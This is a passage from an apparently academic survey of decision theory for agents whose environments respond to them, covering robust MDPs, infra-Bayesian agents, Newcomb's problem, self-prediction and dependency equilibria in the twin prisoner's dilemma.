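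If the environment's response jumps, there may be no stable model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the agent predicts a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared error. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. An agent that retrains on the latest outcome predicts 0, then 1, then 0 again, and makes the largest possible error each time. Jumps like this occur in practice. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) mention schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, which makes graduation rates change abruptly at the cutoff.

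One solution is to let the agent randomise among models. Suppose it predicts 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half, and the outcome is 1 when it predicts 0.49 and 0 when it predicts 0.51. Its average squared error is 0.2601. On the same outcomes, any single prediction would average at least 0.25, so the mixture is almost stable.

Farina and Perdomo prove that many ordinary learning algorithms find such mixtures without any assumption about how the data respond. An algorithm's regret is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best single model on the same data. If the regret after T rounds is R, choosing at random among the T models the algorithm has used gives a mixture that is stable to within R/T. For a "no-regret" algorithm, R/T shrinks towards zero as T grows. In the example above, one such algorithm predicts the average of all past outcomes, which keeps its predictions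 close to 1/2.

Regret compares models on the data already observed, even though a different model would have produced different data. By this measure, an agent that always takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has no regret, because the opaque box was empty every time. An agent that always takes one box has a regret of $1,000 a round, although it earns $999,000 a round more than the first agent.

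## Friendly, indifferent and hostile environments

An environment that responds to the agent's policy can help or harm the agent to varying degrees. So far, the placers in the two-door game have been friendly, indifferent or hostile, with nothing in between. Ortega and Legg use a single number to represent the whole range.

### A scale from friend to foe

In their model, each side has a default way of choosing and pays a cost for departing from it. Let Q(x) be the default probability of the agent's action x, and Q(z) the default probability of the environment's option z. The two sides then choose new probabilities, P(x) and P(z). The cost depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If U(x, z) is the agent's utility, the objective is

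J = E[U(x, z)] − (1/α) D(P(x)‖Q(x)) − (1/β) D(P(z)‖Q(z)).

The agent chooses P(x) to maximise J, and a larger α reduces the penalty for departing from its default. The number β describes the environment, which is friendly if β is positive, because it also maximises J, and hostile if β is negative, because it minimises J. When β is negative, the last term adds to J, so it still discourages the environment from moving far from its default. As β approaches 0, the penalty for departing grows so large that the environment keeps to its default whatever the agent does, which makes it a fixed environment.

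The best responses are

P(x) = Q(x) exp(αU(x)) / N and P(z) = Q(z) exp(βU(z)) / M.

Here U(x) is the expected utility of action x given the environment's probabilities, U(z) is the agent's expected utility from option z given the agent's own probabilities, and N and M make each set of probabilities add up to 1. A friendly environment shifts probability towards options that suit the agent's policy, and a hostile one shifts it away.

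Suppose the default odds in the two-door game are 0.4 for door 1 and 0.6 for door 2. If the agent always guesses door 2, U(z) is 1 when the prize is behind door 2 and 0 when it is behind door 1. The prize is then behind door 2 with probability 0.6e^β / (0.6e^β + 0.4). The table gives the agent's expected winnings.

| β | Fair coin | Always door 1 | Always door 2 | Average of the two pure guesses |
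|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

If the agent guesses by tossing a fair coin, both doors have the same U(z), so every environment keeps its default. Ortega and Legg simulated these four environments for 1,000 rounds with two agents. One tossed a fair coin every round, and the other guessed door 1 for 500 rounds and then door 2 for 500. Both used each door about equally often, but the predictable agent won more often than the coin-tosser when β was positive and less often when it was negative.

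### Equilibrium on the scale

When both sides respond to each other, there is always at least one equilibrium pair of probabilities. Ortega and Legg prove that, at equilibrium, all the options a side uses give it the same payoff once the penalty for departing from the default is included. For the environment, βU(z) − log(P(z)/Q(z)) must be the same for every z in use.

For example, take β = −1 and an agent that always guesses door 2. The figure is −1 − log(0.356/0.6) for door 2 and −log(0.644/0.4) for door 1, and both come to −0.48. The placer would like to move the prize away from door 2 even more often, but the added penalty would be larger than the gain. An ordinary Nash equilibrium has no such penalty, so the options in use have equal expected payoffs.

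The formulas also show how hostile the environment must be before the agent randomises. When α is so large that departures carry no penalty for the agent, the threshold is β = −0.41 (the logarithm of 0.4/0.6). Above it, the prize is behind door 2 more than half the time even if the agent always guesses that door, so the agent should always guess door 2. Below it, the agent's equilibrium probability of guessing door 2 is 1/2 + 0.2/|β|. This is 0.70 at β = −1 and 0.60 at β = −2, and it approaches 1/2 as hostility grows.

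The agent wins half the time in each of these mixed equilibria, but it could do slightly better by committing. At β = −1, if the agent shows the placer that it will guess door 2 with probability 0.6, she puts the prize there with probability 0.55, and the agent wins 51% of the time. The equilibrium differs because it maximises J, which includes the placer's costs as well as the agent's winnings.

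Ortega and Legg also tested a game with four arms, whose payoffs followed roughly normal distributions. The average payoffs rose in equal steps from −0.2 to 0.2 while the standard deviations fell from 2 to 1, so the arm with the highest average was also the most predictable. They gave the agent an α of 30, which made it highly responsive, and varied β from −3 to 3. Near β = 0, the agent mostly chose the arm with the highest average. Hostile environments lowered the payoffs of whichever arms the agent favoured, so it spread its choices. In friendly environments it settled on one arm, and as β rose it switched to arms with lower averages and higher variance.

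This is because a spread-out distribution is easier to shift. For an exact normal distribution with variance σ², a friendly environment raises the average payoff of an arm that the agent always chooses by βσ². At β = 0.5, this would raise the most predictable arm's average from 0.2 to 0.7 and the least predictable arm's from −0.2 to 1.8. The shifts in the experiment were smaller because Ortega and Legg cut off the tails of the distributions, but they were still large enough that an agent that mistook a friendly environment for an indifferent one would have chosen the wrong arm.

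In another experiment, the agent classified 25 points on a grid while the environment chose their labels. With a fixed classifier and β = −0.1, labels changed mainly near the boundary between the two classes. At β = −1, nearly all of them flipped. The agent recovered much of its accuracy by randomising slightly among classifiers.

### Planning for the worst case in a set

To use this scale, the agent needs to know the default odds and β. Often it knows only that the environment is one of several, with no basis for giving each a probability. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for this situation in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. The agent works out the lowest expected utility that each option could have under any probability distribution in a set C, and chooses the option for which this minimum is highest:

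choose f to maximise the minimum, over P in C, of E_P[u(f)].

Suppose the agent knows only that the prize is behind door 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. Always guessing door 2 guarantees it an average of 0.4, always guessing door 1 guarantees 0.3, and tossing a fair coin guarantees 0.5. So the agent should toss the coin, even if nobody is working against it. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this rule from axioms weaker than those of expected utility theory. Under one of these axioms, a person who is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either bet. The rule is the opposite of the one that described Baccelli's manager, who always counted on the most favourable distribution.

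An adversary restricted to a set can choose any distribution in it. Ortega and Legg's hostile environment has no such limit, but its penalty grows as it moves further from the default. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought robust methods from control engineering into economics, study both kinds of adversary. If the set contains every distribution within some distance of the default, then under suitable conditions each size of set has a matching penalty rate that leads to the same choice. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier on the size of the set, which measures how much more harm the adversary could do if the set were slightly larger.

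The match depends on the problem, so the two adversaries can still rank policies differently. With β = −1, the placer moves a distance of 0.12 from the default odds when the agent always guesses door 2, 0.09 when it always guesses door 1, and not at all when it tosses a coin, so no single boundary reproduces all three responses.

As the adversary gets stronger, the agent's behaviour also changes differently with a set than with a penalty. With a set, the agent always guesses door 2 until the boundary is 0.02 from the default, where the set first includes even odds. Beyond that point, it chooses by tossing a fair coin. With a penalty, its probability of guessing door 2 falls gradually from 1 towards 1/2. The gradual change seems easier to defend when nobody knows exactly where the boundary should be.

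### Chosen once or chosen afresh

A robust Markov decision process applies worst-case choice to repeated decisions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it as an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single one. The agent chooses a policy to maximise its discounted reward under the worst member of the set. In practice, the set usually contains all transition probabilities within some distance of an estimate from data.

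With more than one round, the worst case depends on when the adversary chooses. Suppose the agent plays the two-door game twice and, after its first guess, sees where the prize was.

| What the placer can do | Most the agent can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Choose one door for both rounds | 1.5 |
| Choose a door afresh in each round | 1 |
| Choose odds once, then draw a door at those odds in each round | 1 |

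If the placer has to use the same door in both rounds, the agent can toss a coin for its first guess and then choose the door where the prize was. It wins the first round half the time and the second round always. If the placer can choose again before the second round, the agent learns nothing useful from the first result, and tossing a coin both times is the best it can do.

When the placer chooses the odds only once, her rule can't change between rounds. But if she chooses even odds, the agent can learn nothing useful. The agent gains from a fixed rule here only if it also knows that the rule specifies a definite door.

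Grand-Clément analyses a similar game that never ends, in which each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the placer always uses the same door, an agent that tosses a coin every round has an expected discounted total of 5 prizes, while an agent that learns from the first round has 9.5. If the placer can choose a new door each round, no policy can guarantee an expected total above 5, and the agent can guarantee 5 without memory.

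### Rectangularity

The adversary's choices may also be linked across states. Suppose a boat sails north and then returns south. Each leg takes one hour with the wind behind it and three hours against it, and the wind keeps the same direction all day. The trip takes four hours whether the wind blows north or south. A planner who lets the adversary choose the wind separately for each leg will prepare for a six-hour trip.

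A set of transition probabilities is rectangular if the adversary can choose probabilities separately in each state and every combination of those choices is in the set. The name comes from geometry, where a rectangle contains every pairing of a permitted width with a permitted height. The planner who expects six hours has replaced the set of two winds with the smallest rectangular set that contains both.

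Two versions are common. In an *s-rectangular* set, the adversary chooses separately for each state, but the choice covers all the agent's actions in that state together. In an *sa-rectangular* set, it chooses separately for each combination of state and action. In a single round at the two doors, an s-rectangular adversary is like the hostile placer who hides the prize without knowing the guess, and an sa-rectangular adversary is like the one who foresees it. Grand-Clément shows that an adversary who chooses afresh after seeing only the state is as strong as an s-rectangular one, and an adversary who also sees the action is as strong as an sa-rectangular one.

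Rectangularity matters because it keeps the problem solvable. The agent can use a robust version of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over φ, min over P in 𝒫(s), of Σ φ(a) P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here φ is the agent's probability distribution over actions, 𝒫(s) is the set of transition probabilities available to the adversary in state s, and the sum runs over actions a and next states s′. As with the ordinary equation, there is only one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it from any initial guess.

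The equation takes the minimum in each state separately, which is valid only if the adversary can also choose the transition probabilities in each state separately. Such an adversary is called rectangular. When the agent's policy is fixed and memoryless, a rectangular adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which its actions are transition probabilities and its reward is the agent's loss. *Learning to Design Games* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) also treats the environment as the decision-maker, and trains mazes to lengthen an agent's path.

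Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one known policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof that turns a road map into a decision process. The agent has no choices and earns 1 whenever it visits its home town. The adversary sets the probabilities of where the agent goes next from each town, and the probabilities of arriving at each town must also add up to 1. The adversary can hold the agent's reward to a certain minimum only if some route visits every town exactly once before returning home. Deciding whether such a route exists is known to be NP-hard.

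### When the agent can remember more than the adversary

Rectangularity alone doesn't guarantee that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer. In the two-round game with one door for both rounds, the equation would give a value of 0.5 for each round and 1 for the game, but the agent can guarantee 1.5. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) work out when the equation is correct in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They let each side's choices depend on the whole history, on the current state and the time, or on the current state alone, which makes nine combinations. They also vary the adversary's set and whether the agent can randomise.

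| Adversary's set | Can the agent randomise? | Combinations where the equation is always correct |
|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | Yes or no | 9 of 9 |
| s-rectangular, includes all mixtures of its members | Yes | 9 of 9 |
| s-rectangular, may lack some mixtures | Yes | 7 of 9 |
| s-rectangular, with or without mixtures | No | 6 of 9 |

In every combination that fails, the agent can use more information than the adversary. Wang and colleagues explain that the equation fails when the agent can use this advantage to learn something about the adversary, such as a placer who must keep to one door. Allowing mixtures lets her choose even odds, so the agent has nothing to learn and the equation holds again.

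An agent that can't randomise may also use its memory in place of a coin. Suppose it sees an irrelevant coin toss before play starts, and the placer's choices can depend only on the current state and the time. The agent can guess door 1 throughout if the coin landed heads and door 2 throughout if it landed tails. The placer can't respond to the toss, so the agent wins half the time on average. The robust Bellman equation doesn't account for this because it uses only the current state, where an agent that can't randomise seems certain to lose.

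*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes a remark from a 2005 paper by Garud Iyengar that an agent facing an adversary who chooses only once should not restrict itself to memoryless policies. Wang and colleagues' results show that this is false for sa-rectangular sets of environments. With such a set, the adversary can fix the worst response to every action in advance, and these responses together form a single environment in the set. No policy, even one with memory, can do better in that environment than the best memoryless policy.

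### The charge of excessive caution

One objection to worst-case planning is that it prepares for things that won't happen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that too strong an adversary leads to impractical policies, while too weak a one leaves the agent exposed to changes it could have foreseen.

One reply is to use data to decide how large the set of possible environments should be. If the set is built by a method that includes the true environment 95% of the time, the resulting policy earns at least its guaranteed reward at least 95% of the time. This justifies trusting the guarantee, though a less cautious policy might still have earned more.

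Another reply is to give the adversary only as much freedom as the situation allows. Wang and colleagues describe a shop that orders stock each day without knowing the demand. In an sa-rectangular model, demand could be low whenever the shop orders a lot and high whenever it orders little, as if customers were trying to ruin it. An s-rectangular model rules this out because demand can't depend on the order. For a self-driving car at a junction, they think the sa-rectangular model is natural, since turning left and turning right lead to different roads with unrelated hazards.

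Sometimes the adversary gains nothing from being free to vary its choices from state to state. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) discusses sets in which a few hidden factors, each varying independently, determine the transitions in every state. These sets need not be rectangular, but if rewards don't depend on the next state, a policy's worst case is the same as in the sa-rectangular set built from them. This is because each factor's most harmful value is the same in every state.

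An adversary with more freedom than seems realistic may also compensate for what the model leaves out. Wang and colleagues imagine a program that learns to bid in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and then must bid in auctions where the winner pays their own bid. Its rivals may adapt to its past bids in ways too complicated to model, but an adversary that remembers the whole history can stand in for them.

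These replies help with choosing the set, but they don't change the rule for using it. A single disastrous environment in the set can determine the agent's choice, however unlikely that environment is. Excluding it requires judging it too improbable to matter, but the agent turned to worst-case planning because it couldn't make such judgements.

### Worst cases that include a predictor

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, extends worst-case choice to agents that learn and to environments that predict them. An infra-Bayesian agent can assign probabilities where it has grounds for them, and otherwise keeps a set of possibilities and assumes the worst of them.

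Learning is a problem for maxmin expected utility because new information can make the agent abandon a good plan. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn at random, and a ticket pays 1 if it is yellow. If it isn't, the holder is told so and must bet on red or black, and the ticket pays 1 if the bet is right. In advance, planning to bet on black is better, because the ticket then pays on black or yellow, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. Planning to bet on red guarantees a probability of only 1/3.

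Now the holder hears that the ball isn't yellow. If she updates every distribution in her set in the usual way, the probability of red is at least 1/3, but the probability of black could be 0. She therefore switches to red, against her plan.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping a record of what the agent would have received in the cases that the observation rules out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe each member of the set as a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b. It gives a payoff function f the value

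λE_μ[f] + b,

and the agent uses the lowest value that any member gives. If y is the probability of yellow, hearing "not yellow" reduces the scale to 1 − y and adds y to the offset. Betting on red is then worth 1/3 + y, which could be as low as 1/3. Betting on black is worth (2/3 − y) + y, which is 2/3 whatever y is. The holder therefore keeps to her plan.

To deal with predictors, the theory evaluates whole policies and treats the prediction as part of what the adversary chooses. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent doesn't know which forecast was made, so the adversary can choose either one. Histories in which the agent's act contradicts the forecast are impossible, and the theory gives them the best possible value, so the adversary never gains by choosing a wrong forecast. The worst case is therefore a correct forecast, which yields $1,000,000 if the agent's policy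 is to take one box and $1,000 if it is to take both. The agent takes one box without having to settle whether its choice causes the prediction or is only evidence of it.

The method fails in some versions of the problem. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. Even if the agent would do so, the adversary can choose the forecast that it would take both. The second box is then empty, so the agent never sees it full and nothing it does contradicts the forecast. Every policy therefore has a worst case in which the second box is empty and the agent can get at most $1,000. But a policy of taking only the second box when it is full would in fact have earned $1,000,000.

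Adding a little noise solves this problem. If the predictor sometimes fills the box even when it expects the agent to take both, an agent that plays many times will eventually see a full box and prove the forecast wrong. With enough repetitions, the theory then recommends taking only the full box.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. When they gave it a set with a single member, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

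They then gave it two arms whose chances of paying out could change every round within known limits, 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed it an average of 0.4 rather than 0.3. The Bayesian agents did worse in their worst case, but Aryal and colleagues had made each of them certain of one extreme combination of chances, and they acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent never switches, even if the first arm keeps paying more, which makes sense if someone may be trying to lure it into switching but is wasteful otherwise.

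Aryal and colleagues tested the agent on Newcomb's problem with payoffs of $1 and $10 and varied the predictor's accuracy. The agent chose optimally because it compared whole policies, taking one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below. The researchers had told it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and worst-case reasoning seems to have played no part.

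The most informative experiment had two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, but not in "safe" ones, each pull of the better arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was better but none for whether the world was risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward. Regret is how much less an agent earned than the best policy for the true world would have.

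| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in mostly risky worlds as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, it nearly always chose the worse arm. The reported figures imply about 100 rounds, in which the better arm would have earned about 70 on average, so the agent lost more than half of that by being cautious.

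By the same figures, each pull of the better arm gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. An agent that knew which arm was better should therefore avoid it if the chance of a risky world was above 4%. The Bayesian agent's prior of 1% was below this threshold, but a prior of 5% would have been above it. The infra-Bayesian agent did not have to estimate that chance, but it gave up the full gain of 0.4 per pull in safe worlds even where risky worlds were rare.

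## Predicting the agent and the environment together

Most of the agents described so far had beliefs about their environment and then chose what to do. An agent can also have beliefs about its own future actions and how they are connected with what others do. Such beliefs are useful when others are trying to predict the agent. They can also change what it is rational to choose, because the agent may then learn something about the others from its own action.

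### How much each model has to remember

Baltieri and colleagues distinguish models of the environment, the agent and the joint process, and also ask how much of the past each model must track. They treat two histories as the same state if a model makes the same predictions after both. Only the joint model can leave out cases that this agent and this environment never reach together.

In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit. In each round the agent either resets the bit with a fair coin toss or holds it, leaving it unchanged. The agent then gets a reading of the bit that is wrong with a fixed probability, say 0.2. It first resets the bit, then holds it, and holds it once more if the reading after the first hold is 1. Then it starts again with a reset.

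A full model of this environment needs infinitely many states. If a reset gives a reading of 1, the bit is 1 with probability 0.8. Every further hold that gives a 1 multiplies the odds by four, so the probability rises to 0.94, then 0.985, then 0.996, and never reaches 1. Each value gives a different probability that the next hold will show a 1, so no two of these histories can share a state.

The agent model needs only three states, for an agent that is about to reset, to hold for the first time or to hold for the second time. The joint process needs five, because the routine never holds more than twice in a row:

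| Next action | Readings since the last reset | Probability that the bit is 1 | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | 0.50 |
| First hold | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| First hold | 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Second hold | 1, then 1 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Second hold | 0, then 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Baltieri and colleagues then define a restricted environment model, which predicts observations only for actions that the agent actually takes. Here it has six states. Five match the states of the joint process, and the sixth means "no answer". The model enters that state as soon as someone asks about an action the agent would not have taken at that point, and never leaves it. They prove that a joint model always determines the restricted environment model, which has at most one more state than the joint model.

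### What the small model cannot answer

Suppose the readings have been 1, 1 and 1. The full model gives a probability of 0.79 that a third hold would show a 1, but the six-state model gives no prediction. It also gives no prediction for resetting the bit when the routine calls for a hold, although the full model gives even odds. The six-state model therefore can't be used to find out whether another routine would keep better track of the bit.

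A longer record of the same routine wouldn't help. This agent never holds three times in a row, so an environment that erased the bit on every third consecutive hold would produce the same joint process. The two environments would therefore have the same restricted model.

The joint model is small because the agent follows a routine. If the agent tossed a coin each round to decide whether to reset or hold, every sequence of actions would be possible, and the joint model would need infinitely many states too. Baltieri and colleagues therefore warn that a compact model learned from an agent's own behaviour may describe only the interaction that took place, and not how the environment would respond to other actions.

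### Probabilities for one's own acts

An observer can use a joint model to predict what the agent will do next. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent can use one to predict its own choice while it is still deciding. Spohn and Isaac Levi think it can't, a view known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, discusses two of their arguments. One relies on the premise that a person's probabilities can be measured by the bets they would accept. Suppose having tea rather than coffee is worth $1 to someone. If a ticket pays $5 when she drinks coffee, she should be willing to pay up to $4 for it, and then drink coffee. If that price measured her probability of drinking coffee, it would be 0.8. But she should pay up to $49 for a ticket that pays $50, which would make the probability 0.98, and nothing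 for a ticket that pays 50 cents. The prices depend on what each ticket would give her reason to do, so they don't measure how likely she was to choose coffee.

The other argument is that an agent has no use for probabilities of her own acts. To compare two acts, she needs the probability of each state, perhaps given the act, but the probability of the act itself appears in neither Savage's formula nor Jeffrey's. This seems too quick, because in Death in Damascus a causal theorist can't tell which city is safer without considering how likely she is to go to each. Rabinowicz also concludes that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction.

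In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi rejects Rabinowicz's criticisms of the view stated in the title. He also disputes Rabinowicz's claim that the view, even if true, would matter less to theories of rational choice and games than its supporters think.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek goes further than Rabinowicz and suggests several uses for probabilities of one's own options. According to Vavova, he also thinks that the opposing view conflicts with mainstream epistemology and has absurd consequences. He asks, for example, why someone should know less about her own mind than onlookers do. Liu and Price reply that this is to be expected, because a person who asks herself what she will do normally answers by considering what she has reason to do, whereas an onlooker considers evidence about her.

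The 2026 paper *Prediction and Decision* describes a hypothetical volunteer with a brain chip that lets neuroscientists control the volunteer's thoughts. The neuroscientists say they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer believes them, and so predicts the walk without having decided to take it.

Part of the dispute may be about what "probability" means. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that deliberation excludes prediction if a probability is defined by willingness to bet, as in the work of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, but that a trivial extension of his model removes the conflict. This seems right about the tea drinker, who may still have a probability of drinking coffee even though her bets don't reveal it.

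Even someone who accepts such probabilities may not be able to make every prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests that an agent's free choice may sometimes be unpredictable even to someone with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the choice isn't random. One example is an agent that is told which door it is predicted to guess and always guesses the other one.

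### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, design agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. They start from the difficulty of learning among other learners. If the others form beliefs about the agent, it can predict them accurately only by taking those beliefs into account, so it has to include itself in what it models.

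A "universe" here is a rule that generates the whole joint process of agent and environment. After every history, it gives a probability for the agent's next action and then for the observation that follows. The agent starts with a prior over several universes and updates it with Bayes' rule after every observation and every action of its own.

As an earlier section explained, an agent that is uncertain only about its environment learns nothing from its own actions. If it is uncertain about its universe, it can learn from them, because the candidate universes may differ in how the agent behaves.

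A small example in their appendix translates easily to the two-door game. Suppose the agent thinks two universes are equally likely:

| | Agent guesses door 1 | Prize is behind door 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Universe 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Universe 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Within each universe, the guess and the prize's placement are independent. An agent that ignores what its guess might reveal considers the prize equally likely to be behind either door, so it expects to win half the time. But if the agent treats its guess as evidence, guessing door 1 makes universe 1 nine times as likely as universe 2. It then expects to win with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same is true for door 2.

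Meulemans and colleagues measure this kind of connection by the mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment. In the example, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it is 0, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

Meulemans and colleagues expect such connections to be common, because two agents may share an origin, like organisms with the same genes or AI systems built from the same model, or may have found similar solutions to the same problem. They also prove that the Solomonoff prior, a standard prior that favours simple universes, always includes some connection of this kind, because similar agents take less information to describe together than separately.

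The agent follows an evidential rule, picking the policy with the highest expected reward when each action counts as evidence about which universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as acting as if the choice of action decided which universe the agent lives in. For example, if every universe is deterministic, taking an action rules out the universes in which the agent would have done something else. The agent chooses the action for which the remaining universes give the highest expected reward.

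This gives Spohn and Levi part of what they wanted. Once the agent has worked out what each action would be evidence of, the overall probability of taking that action no longer affects the choice. But that probability can't be 0, because Bayes' rule can't be used to condition on an event with probability 0. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent must give every possible history a positive probability.

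They also study agents that plan only a few steps ahead and predict their own later actions to estimate what happens after that. Self-prediction is directly useful to these agents.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself, and knows that it is doing so. With the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues use, the agent gets:

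| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting is better by 1 whatever the twin does, so an agent that assumes the twin's choice is independent of its own should defect.

Now suppose the agent assigns probability c to the twin making the same choice as it does, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is worth 2c, and defecting is worth c + 3(1 − c) = 3 − 2c, so cooperating is better when c is above 3/4. For an exact copy, c is 1, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

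Meulemans and colleagues also consider two identical agents that don't know they are identical. They play repeatedly, but each cares only about its payoff in the current round, so neither cooperates to encourage cooperation later. Each assigns prior probability α to the other player being a copy of itself, and 1 − α to the other player's policy being drawn independently from the same list of deterministic policies as its own.

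The two players always make the same choice, and this gradually persuades them that they are copies. Let m be the prior probability that a policy drawn from the list would have made the choices seen so far. If the players are copies, only one policy has to fit the record. If they aren't, two separately drawn policies have to fit it, which is less likely by a factor of m. The probability of facing a copy is therefore

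α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Cooperating is better by 1 against a copy, and defecting is better by 1 against anyone else. So the agent cooperates when it thinks that the other player is more likely than not to be a copy. Suppose α is 0.2, and m falls as follows:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability of facing a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
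| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

Both players switch to cooperation in the fourth round. They keep cooperating after that, because m can never rise.

The result depends heavily on the prior. If policies that never stop defecting against a defector have a combined prior probability of at least 0.25, m never falls below 0.25, and both players defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because a universe with two identical agents is simpler, with a description about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity.

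### Dependency and embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, because each player could gain by defecting if the other's policy stayed the same. Spohn proposed a different concept, the dependency equilibrium, which Meulemans and colleagues restate. It starts from a joint probability distribution p over the actions of all the players. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every action that a player might take has the highest expected payoff available to that player, where the expected payoff of an action a is

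Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b), summing over the other players' possible actions b.

The probabilities of the other players' actions can therefore depend on a. If p assigns probability 0 to a, then p(b | a) is undefined. Spohn's definition then obtains its value from a sequence of distributions that converge to p and give every action positive probability.

For example, suppose both twins cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, a twin's expected payoff is 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. As ε shrinks to 0, the distribution approaches one in which both twins cooperate with certainty, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

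There are other dependency equilibria. For example, if each twin cooperates half the time and their choices match 75% of the time, both actions are worth 1.5. In a correlated equilibrium, by contrast, a player who considers disobeying the mediator assumes that the others will still follow their own suggestions. Under that assumption, defecting is always better in the prisoner's dilemma.

Spohn's definition uses a probability distribution that covers each player's own actions, which seems odd given his view that deliberating agents have no such probabilities. But the test for an equilibrium depends only on which actions are possible and on the probabilities given each action.

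Meulemans and colleagues adapt the idea to policies that agents follow. They begin with a shared distribution q over the universes that are possible given how the agents are related. An agent evaluates actions that its policy might take using the true probabilities of what follows, and actions that its policy would never take using the probabilities that q gives. A set of policies is an *embedded equilibrium* if each is a best response by this standard and the universe that the policies generate is one of those in q.

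Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium if q contains only universes in which they act alike. An agent that considers defecting then concludes that its twin would defect too. Any Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, for a q in which the other policies stay the same whatever the agent does. The distribution in which the twins match 75% of the time isn't an embedded equilibrium, because twins who each tossed their own coin would match only half the time. To match more often, they would need correlated private signals. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with such signals, any dependency equilibrium corresponds to an embedded one.

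In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent has its own beliefs instead of sharing q. Its policy must be a best response to those beliefs, and the beliefs must give the correct probability to every history the agents' policies can produce. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would follow actions that no policy takes. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but the reverse isn't true.

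### When play converges

Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents eventually come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium under these assumptions:

- The same game repeats forever, every player sees all the actions, and each knows its own payoffs.
- Each agent's beliefs have a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the universe that the agents' policies really generate.
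- Each agent's beliefs also have a grain of uncertainty.
- Each agent always follows a best response to its beliefs.

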